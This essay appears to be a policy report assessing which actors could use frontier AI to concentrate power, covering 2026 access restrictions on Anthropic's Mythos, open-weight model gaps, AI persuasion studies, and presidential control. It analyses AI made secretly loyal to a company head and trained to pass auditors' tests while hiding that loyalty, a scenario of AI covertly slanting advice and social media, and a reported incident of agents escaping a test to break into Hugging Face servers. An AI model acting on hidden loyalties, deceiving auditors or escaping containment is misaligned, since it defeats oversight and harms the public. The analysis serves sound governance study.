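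Anthropic widened access in stages. On 2 June, it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It did not publish the full list, but SecurityWeek, citing the Financial Times, said that the list included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In August, Anthropic began offering some customers the results of Mythos's work without letting them instruct the model directly (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Such a customer might receive a patch for a flaw but could not ask for an attack that exploited the flaw. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

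Governments have had their own ways of getting access. Anthropic discussed Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials around the time of the April announcement, and both the US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved American public bodies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). They use it in a part of Amazon's cloud that is run by US citizens and meets the rules for handling arms-related data.

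Between April and July, some of the organisations in the earlier programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos to review eight working systems in twelve days. The firm says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. An attacker could save labour in the same way.

### Whether the state outranks every layer

Each of these companies operates in a country whose government has legal authority over it and can use force. One view is that governments therefore have final control over access to AI, because a government can order a company to hand over or switch off anything it owns.

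The US government tested part of that view on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own employees. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for every customer, late the same evening according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

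Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

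Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented and noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Some observers wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners and gave the authorities their details.

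This is strong evidence that the US government can deny AI to others. It overrode Anthropic, a leading developer, within hours by sending one letter, before any court or legislature had considered the order. If Anthropic had refused, the government could probably still have enforced the order by telling cloud companies to stop renting machines to Anthropic. The government also gained some ability to see who was using OpenAI's newest model.

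The June order is much weaker evidence that a government could use a company's AI without the company's help or change whom it serves. Officials who seized the weights and a data centre would have a working model, but they would need skilled people to retrain it, keep it running and build the next one. They might hire or threaten those people, but either would take longer than sending the company an order.

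The order may even have made access more exclusive for a time. By Anthropic's account, the order barred foreigners but did not mention the company's American employees. After Anthropic cut off its customers, those employees could have been almost the only people still allowed to use Mythos 5. To stop a company from concentrating power, a government would have to restrict what the company does with its own models, which export controls do not do.

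Any one government also has less power over companies based in other countries. The United States cannot give orders to ASML or TSMC as directly as it can to Anthropic, and it has even less authority over a Chinese developer.

A government might be unable to enforce an order against a company if the government's army relied on AI secretly loyal to the company's leader. Nothing like this had happened by late 2026, so for now the US government seems to outrank the American companies. This doesn't settle which officials would control that authority in a crisis.

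### How long an advantage lasts

Open-weight models limit how long anyone can keep a capability exclusive. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies. The developer also cannot monitor or ban users, who can often remove the model's safeguards. How long an exclusive advantage lasts therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail private ones.

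AISI measured the gap for hacking in July 2026. It tested models on 70 separate security tasks and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the tasks as the best private models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it got as far as a private model released just under seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

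AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest private American models. But its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The result may overstate GLM-5.3's ability relative to Fable 5, because Anthropic designed Fable 5 to block some security work.

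In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading private models on a combined measure of cyber ability. That measure draws mostly on tests of building attacks, which is harder than finding bugs. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. He seems to have been roughly right, but open-weight models had not yet caught up at exploiting bugs.

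Across all abilities, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work such as planning a coup.

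Falling prices bring these capabilities to more people. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long runs on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

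Cheap open-weight models also help people who would resist a takeover, because a legislature or newspaper can run one without a company's permission. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that when only a few partners can use a model, as with Mythos, strong open-weight models make it easier for everyone else to judge how dangerous that model is.

Actors who have a model's weights still need chips to run it. Suppose a ruler and his opponents have equally good models, but he can run a million copies and they can run a thousand. They could check some of what he does, but they could not match his surveillance or replace the officials he controls. If prices fall, both sides can run more copies, but the ratio stays the same unless one side spends more. Open-weight models therefore reduce an advantage in model quality much more than an advantage in the number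 of copies an actor can run.

Open-weight developers can also delay publishing their models' weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, and at first gave only selected security partners access. During those months, Z.ai controlled access to its model much as Anthropic controlled access to Mythos.

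Whether a lead of four to seven months is enough to seize power depends on how fast AI is improving. At the 2026 pace, it would allow a great deal of hacking, but probably not replacing an army. The lead could become much more valuable if one company automated its research. Suppose that company starts six months ahead of the best open-weight model, then works at five times the usual pace for half a year while everyone else carries on as before. It makes 30 months of ordinary progress while the open-weight developers make six, so its lead grows from six months to 30.

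Rivals could shorten that lead by training their own models on the answers of the company's best model, as long as the company kept selling access to it. The company could prevent this by keeping the model to itself, and Stix and colleagues expect developers to do this more often as competition intensifies.

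## Leaders and insiders of frontier AI companies

A company that automated its AI research and kept the results to itself could build a long lead before anyone outside noticed. The case for ranking its leaders first has four premises: insiders use the strongest models before anyone else does, automation removes the staff who could object, insiders could give AI systems a secret loyalty, and outsiders could not detect that loyalty. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

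### The four premises

The claim that insiders get early access is the easiest to accept, because companies already use their models for weeks or months before release. Davidson told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that companies get exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene substantially in AI development to get it. Some insiders may also be able to use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which do whatever the user asks because nobody has trained them to refuse.

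That advantage could grow without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues give an example in which AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If a company's own AI raised that to nine times a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, since two threefold gains multiply to nine. Better algorithms don't require new data centres, so outsiders who watch for large chip orders would see nothing unusual.

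The premise about staff is less secure. Davidson argued that a company head who told his employees about a planned coup could not keep it secret, because they are part of the wider society and would talk. The company head could tell fewer people if AI did more of the work. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic. But those engineers still worked there and could notice something odd. The premise requires a much later stage of automation, in which hardly anyone at the company understands how the next model is trained.

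Insiders other than the chief executive might also instil a secret loyalty in a model. Davidson thought the people best placed to do this would be those who shape a model's character and goals late in its training. A conspiracy would be stronger if it also included the people who test the model, so he favoured keeping the two groups' work separate. An executive has more authority than these employees, but may need their skills until AI can replace them.

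Davidson's main doubt is whether a secret loyalty would stay hidden. Five years after a company releases a secretly loyal model, someone might invent a new test and detect the loyalty in a stored copy. Training records could also reveal it. A president who openly demands loyal AI does not face this risk. Davidson thought a company might remain unsure of success through most of an intelligence explosion.

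But he expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can hide goals of their own. A company could set a million capable AI systems to work on the problem in advance, while a single system hiding its own goals would have to improvise.

Even an undetected loyalty in a company's AI might not spread to the army's systems. Davidson thinks armies would probably control their drones with hundreds of specialised systems rather than a general-purpose chatbot. The company's AI would have to help design many of these systems so that they ultimately obeyed the plotters. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. But Davidson suggested that controlling 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

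### A scenario in which a chief executive takes power

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario called AI 2027, has written a detailed story in which the head of an AI company comes to control most of the world's future. It rests on four assumptions:

- Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals a system has remains harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot.
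- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive wants AI to cure diseases and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. He fears that the government will soon panic and push him aside, so he has the company's AI make its successors secretly loyal to him. He tells himself he can decide later whether to use them.

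Later that year, the president creates a committee of officials and company representatives to oversee OpenBrain, and the chief executive loses his special access. But the newest model is already loyal to him, and it passes that loyalty on to its successor. In early 2028, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. The rivals' leaders are suspicious and use their own AI to audit OpenBrain's, but they find nothing.

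By late 2028, OpenBrain's AI is advising almost everyone with ambition, but it gives better advice to the chief executive and his allies than to their opponents. It also makes social media slightly more favorable to him. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and appoints him as an adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him until, without needing a military coup, he is making the decisions for a president who is only a figurehead.

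The chief executive starts out idealistic and vain and only later comes to believe he has a special destiny, which fits the earlier argument that motive may follow opportunity. His plan could also fail at many points. An employee could refuse him access, an auditor could find the loyalty, or his candidate could lose.

The project's team members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20% if AI itself does not take over. The unconditional range would be 1.8% to 18% if the chance of an AI takeover were 10%, which is Davidson's rough guess, and 1% to 10% if it were 50%. The estimate covers only a lone chief executive, and the team thinks it would be higher if it included small groups.

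These numbers are guesses by people who have spent a long time thinking about how such a takeover might happen, which may make it seem more likely to them. Their guesses differ by up to a factor of ten.

The first two assumptions are also in tension, as the project admits. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him. Davidson's partial answer is that a company might have much better tests than outside auditors do. It could then train a model to pass the auditors' tests while keeping its best tests in reserve. But an AI that served the chief executive would look the same from outside as one that was using him, and the project hopes this will deter some people from trying.

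A chief executive could also carry out the plan less secretly by having the company's published rules for its models written so that they tend to settle conflicts between instructions in his favour. Employees might notice, but those who did might be loyal to him or feel unable to intervene.

### Whether quiet influence would be enough

The political part of the story may be its weakest. The AI helps the chief executive mostly by giving his rivals slightly worse advice and him slightly better publicity. Many capable people compete for power, and they look hard for foul play when they lose. Suppose he had a one in a thousand chance of gaining effective control of the country without the AI's secret help. If that help multiplied his odds by ten, his chance would still be about one in a hundred.

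TikTok is a rough comparison. Its Chinese owner had much influence over what millions of Americans watched, but it probably could not have put a candidate friendly to Beijing in the White House without anyone noticing. Promoting the candidate more heavily would have had a greater effect but also been easier to spot.

The counterargument is that a feed of short videos is weak evidence of what an AI could do if it also wrote speeches, advised both parties and had information on what each senator wants. The chief executive would start with money and fame, so his initial chance might be much better than one in a thousand. Much therefore depends on how well AI can persuade people who have not asked to be persuaded.

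Amodei ranks AI companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. A company has no police or courts, and most of the steps it would need to take to build an autocracy would be illegal or, in his words, "exceedingly suspicious". This is a good reason to doubt that a company could seize a country openly, but it is a weaker objection to the AI Futures Project's story, in which the company's chief executive uses the existing state and leaves its officials in place.

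Amodei's one exception was the possibility that companies could "brainwash" their users. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that AI is very persuasive in the right setting, but that such a setting is hard to create.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against several groups of people at changing opinions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The best human persuaders won up to £1,000 in prizes. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

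| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

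AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had become too small to detect after about four and a half months.

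Persuasiveness also differs between companies' models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

In all of these studies, people agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to what a company might secretly do. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the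 subject came up naturally, and at most once in a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

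The covert chatbot had few chances to argue because the policy seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of its group had seen it mention the policy, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% of the group still had not seen it do so. The average person had two or three conversations that touched on the policy, although the researchers were paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

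Low exposure is only part of the explanation. A passing remark also seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Even if the whole covert effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them would be about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

The lasting difference is smaller than the gap between 1 and 21 points, because Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation. If that effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the British study, it would fall to about three points.

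These results count against the claim that companies could brainwash their users with the AI of 2026. But Amodei was writing mainly about much stronger systems that might know a person for years, and nobody has been able to test such systems. Even a very small effect could decide a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.2 percentage points, and a company with a popular chatbot could reach most voters in a state like that. However, people probably hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about basic income, which the researchers chose partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to influence.

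A company that tried harder to influence users through its AI might be caught. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Davidson sees Elon Musk's changes to Grok as an open attempt to promote Musk's political views. If he is right, a company's owner may be willing to use AI for influence, though this isn't evidence that the influence works.

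The scenario also requires the AI to persuade particular officials to do particular things. At one point it talks members of the oversight committee out of seeking more power for themselves. This is a different task from shifting the average opinion of thousands of strangers by a few points, and the donation experiment is the closest any of these studies comes to testing it. Officials who rely on AI for advice may be easier to influence than voters, since they ask for its opinion every day.

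Companies can also exert influence more simply by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. If campaigns on both sides came to depend on one company's models, that company could favour one side even while selling both the same access.

### Checks inside the companies

Some founders of frontier AI companies worried about dictatorship from early on. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work). Sutskever shared this fear and argued that OpenAI should therefore avoid "a structure where you [Musk] could become a dictator if you chose to". The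 AI Futures Project says this worry was part of the reason for OpenAI's nonprofit structure.

The email shows that well-informed insiders took the possibility seriously, but not that any of them wanted to be a dictator. It also shows a problem with relying on good intentions, because each side thought its own control would be safer than somebody else's.

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of the company's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

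Sutskever, one of those three, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. So the board's ability to check Altman depended on who happened to be on it, and the check failed once the staff sided with him.

The episode complicates the premise that staff restrain a chief executive, because in 2023 the staff protected him from the board, whose job was to restrain him. If AI had been doing most of the staff's work, their threat to leave would have carried less weight, and the board might have won. But the board would also have needed control of the AI systems, and a chief executive who had arranged for those systems to obey him could have ignored his dismissal.

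Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Amodei has cited it as an example of the separation of power that AI companies need. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under the company's filing to sell shares to the public, the trust can elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot directly own company stock. On almost all other shareholder votes, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

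Public shareholders would have almost no say. That may help the company resist investors who want it to cut safety work, but it also removes a possible restraint on the founders. The trust is the main remaining check. Its power has no end date, but the company's rules allow that power to be amended. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but they can do so without giving up their votes.

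Amodei is uneasy about his own position. In February 2026, he said that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He has also written that ordinary corporate governance probably isn't adequate for AI companies, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

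The second promise is more relevant to the AI Futures Project's story than any voting structure. A board can remove a chief executive only if it finds out what he is doing. Directors who meet every few weeks would not see what he asks an AI system to do at night unless somebody, or a monitoring system outside his control, alerted them.

Employees are the most likely people to do so, which makes a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 relevant. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had co-written the paper by Stix and colleagues on AI used behind closed doors. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked the three to the investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

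OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

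Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

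The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. An AI company has good reason to control sensitive information, because a spy or a careless employee could do real harm. But the same control lets its leaders decide what outside evaluators learn. In this case, the three researchers published their account within days and the press reported it widely, so the company could not silence them. Someone who discovered a secret loyalty might have a harder time, because proving it would probably require confidential records.

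### Whether a government would act in time

The main objection to ranking company leaders first is that a government could stop them. Governments have courts, police and armies, and the American government has already made Anthropic switch off two models within hours. A government could also absorb a dangerous company into a single national AI project.

The AI Futures Project agrees that a sufficiently worried government should be able to prevent a chief executive from making AI loyal to himself, and thinks this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own. It recommends early transparency about what companies are doing, tamper-proof oversight of all their employees, and the same rules for AI used inside a company as for AI sold to the public.

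But a government can intervene only if it knows there is something to stop. In the scenario, officials take over supervision of OpenBrain a few months after its chief executive has corrupted its AI, and the later merger makes matters worse by giving him his rivals' computers. The government has all the legal powers it needs to stop him, but unknowingly uses them to help him.

A chief executive is more likely to succeed in seizing power through secretly loyal AI if the government and army adopt the AI before anyone discovers the plot. Before they adopt it, he has no force of his own, and officials could cut off his data centres or arrest him. Once they depend on it, discovering the plot might do little to stop him. The dangerous period therefore starts when a company can hide a loyalty in its AI from outsiders and ends when outsiders have a test good enough to find it. A government can protect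 itself during that period by delaying the use of AI in its most sensitive systems.

A race with another country would make it harder to delay using a company's AI. In the scenario, American officials know that the company's rivals are suspicious, but find it unthinkable not to use the best AI while China is close behind. A plotter would also have a reason to hurry the officials because, as Davidson conceded, a coup might require spreading the company's AI unusually fast.

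According to the project, a takeover by a chief executive is also less likely if making AI safe turns out to be difficult. The government might then have to coordinate a slowdown, and it would learn a lot about what was happening inside the companies.

So far, the objection seems stronger than the reply. Governments already test some models before release, and no company has AI that an army cannot do without. That could change quickly if research sped up as Stix and colleagues describe, because by the end of a six-month review, the company's latest model would be a year of ordinary progress ahead of the one under review.

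### If several companies stay close together

The case for company leaders is much weaker without the scenario's third assumption, that one company has a commanding lead. Davidson has suggested that companies with similar AI could audit each other's models. He also told Filan that if a rival's AI controlled half of the military, it would be much less clear that a company could carry out a coup.

Filan suggested that employees who change jobs make it harder for one company to get far ahead, because they take general knowledge of research methods with them. They might also take stories about suspicious behaviour. This protection would fade as AI replaced researchers, because a company's AI systems do not move to competitors.

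However, the lead would not have to be very long. OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals when it absorbs them, and their audits fail because its model is far more capable than theirs. A few months matter far more at the pace of progress in that story than at the pace of 2026, when Anthropic's public lead with Mythos lasted 23 days. Evidence that today's companies are close therefore supports a low ranking for their leaders now, but we can infer little from it about the period after one of them automates its research.

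Competition can also make companies less careful. OpenBrain has poor internal security partly because its managers worry that better security would slow the company down. Evenly matched companies may restrain each other but not a president, who could switch suppliers if one refused him.

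## The US president and executive branch

An American president already has much of the power that a company leader would have to seize. The president commands the armed forces and has authority over the FBI, federal prosecutors and immigration officers. The case for ranking presidents first rests on this authority and three other premises: most frontier AI companies are within American jurisdiction, AI could replace the officials who might refuse a president's orders, and Congress and the courts would act too slowly to stop a president.

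The first two premises describe the present. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how quickly the government can make one of them comply. But they are not enough for a self-coup, because soldiers and federal agents swear an oath to the Constitution and the president has no frontier model of his own. The other two premises are predictions, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has made a detailed case for them.

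### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than the law has. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, so the theory has never described how the government works. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change that within a few years, even without superintelligence. Of the five mechanisms he describes, four would increase what a president can do, and the fifth would increase the president's control over the people and systems that do it.

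Emergency powers let a president act before anyone else can respond, and courts usually defer to him. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein gave his lecture. He imagines a foreign government using AI to attack the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry. AI begins to monitor internet traffic and screen payments. The attack ends after two days, but the monitoring continues. Rozenshtein expects AI to make threats so constant that the emergency never really ends. Courts sometimes refuse a president, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

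AI could also let the government enforce the law almost completely. The government has never had enough staff to pursue every offence, and Congress set harsh penalties knowing that prosecutors would overlook minor cases. In Rozenshtein's example, a president orders a single system to identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and start a case against each one. He can say he is only carrying out the law as Congress wrote it. But officers would still have to arrest and detain people, which costs far more than finding them. Selective enforcement is probably the greater danger, since a president who knew about every tax error in the country could prosecute only his opponents.

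As an example of how a president could use AI to influence information, Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a White House system floods social media with messages tailored to each reader. An Ohio parent who worries about safety sees invented local crime statistics and a claim that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch-hunt. The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, and with AI each extra message costs almost nothing.

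This is probably the weakest of the five mechanisms. Covert persuasion barely moved opinion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. A government might do better by burying bad news than by changing minds, but it would probably need help from social media companies.

AI could weaken oversight of national security by creating what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". Nobody can fully explain an AI system's decisions, and secrecy rules hide them from most people who might question them. In a hypothetical example from Rozenshtein, a foreign AI probes the controls of the east coast's electricity grid at night. An American military AI detects the probe in 30 milliseconds and chooses a counterattack under rules that officials approved in advance. Within three minutes, it has disabled the other country's air defences. The president finds out at breakfast, and congressional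 leaders find out later from the news.

In this scenario, the president loses control too, and power passes to whoever wrote the rules for the counterattack. The scenario is therefore better evidence of weaker oversight than of a stronger president.

Direct control of the bureaucracy matters most, because it would make the other powers easier to use. Rozenshtein describes how, in early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), in which Elon Musk played a leading part, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. DOGE later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. The same technology could search every email and memo for signs of disloyalty.

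The next step would be a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their decisions against it, so a president could in effect apply his views to matters he had never heard of, such as a particular wetlands permit. Someone in the White House would occasionally show him a sample of the model's decisions and correct any he disliked.

The DOGE example is weaker than the lecture suggests. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about the idea, and Rozenshtein said he was relying on press reports and did not know how far DOGE had got with the emails.

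### Whether an AI could stand in for the president

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. In September 2025, American forces struck a boat near Venezuela twice. President Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike, while Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it. If a president's own account differs from an expert's guess about such a prominent decision, it isn't clear what the model should learn.

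Rozenshtein replied that the AI only has to represent the president better than the existing chain of officials does. He expects it to make little difference to famous decisions, which already get attention from people close to the president, but much more difference to obscure ones. He also made a more modest claim than in his lecture, saying that even a 10% increase in the president's power would matter a great deal.

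Goldsmith's second objection was that presidents have good reasons to delegate. Discussion between agencies brings up facts the president doesn't know, so a sensible president might prefer a model trained on the views of an expert secretary of state. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought such a model would still strengthen the president's control.

Goldsmith and Rozenshtein differed most over whether it would be bad for a president to control the executive branch through AI. Goldsmith asked why anyone should call the result a dictatorship if the AI obeyed the law, since presidents are elected and civil servants aren't. Rozenshtein answered that nobody is sure how to build AI that reliably follows the law, and that people should imagine the system in the hands of a president they oppose. The disagreement depends mostly on Goldsmith's condition that the AI obey the law. Carrying out lawful orders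 faster makes a president more effective, but the president escapes a check only if the AI also carries out unlawful orders.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate power in the presidency but disagrees about how. He is less concerned about a model that sends the president's views down to officials than about one that brings the government's information up to the president. He imagines John F. Kennedy consulting the second kind during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing from his human advisers. One screen in the Oval Office would connect to several AI agents, perhaps one for each department, with access to secret and public information.

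DiNapoli considers it inevitable that an AI model will advise the president, because company heads and the president's own subordinates already use AI to make decisions. The law would limit such a model only loosely, because most restrictions on AI in government come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act might require the president to keep records of the model's advice. Congress could also attach conditions to the model's funding. DiNapoli leaves open whether a president could lawfully let the model make decisions for him. He also warns that a model that flattered the president could create an echo chamber.

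Rozenshtein's proposal is close to a singular loyalty, since officials across the government would have to follow the president's preferences. DiNapoli's could amount to exclusive access if the president's AI were much better than the AI available to Congress, the courts and the opposition. With that AI alone, a president would still need officials to carry out a plan, but it might help him find one that fewer of them would recognise as illegal.

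### Officials who can refuse or leak

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) compared the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity resist sudden change. If AI replaced most civil servants, a president could change how the government behaves by editing a prompt, for example to make a welfare system favour one group or to turn a regulator's attention away from a friendly company.

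*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes several checks that would disappear if AI replaced government workers. Officials refuse illegal orders partly out of conscience and partly because a later president might prosecute them, but an AI system has no job or freedom to lose. Officials also expose wrongdoing. Whistleblowers revealed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, but engineers will build government AI to keep secrets. AI could also act across many agencies before a judge could intervene. If it hacked a rival politician, it might be hard to prove that the government was responsible.

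O'Keefe and colleagues say that AI would lack these checks by default, but that may understate how often today's models refuse requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to let the work go ahead. Removing the refusals was sensible in that case, but it shows how a customer can remove an AI system's refusals in one negotiation, while a president facing thousands of reluctant officials has to persuade or replace them.

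Much of O'Keefe and colleagues' agenda concerns building the lost checks into the AI systems themselves. They ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically, answer subpoenas or report abuses to Congress. Legislators might require such features in the systems the government buys. Judges and legislators could also use their own AI to keep up with the executive. But Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the president could veto any new law imposing such limits on the executive.

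These are questions for research, and the answers depend on who writes the system's rules. A company could insist on some limits when it sells AI to the government, as one tried to do in 2026.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

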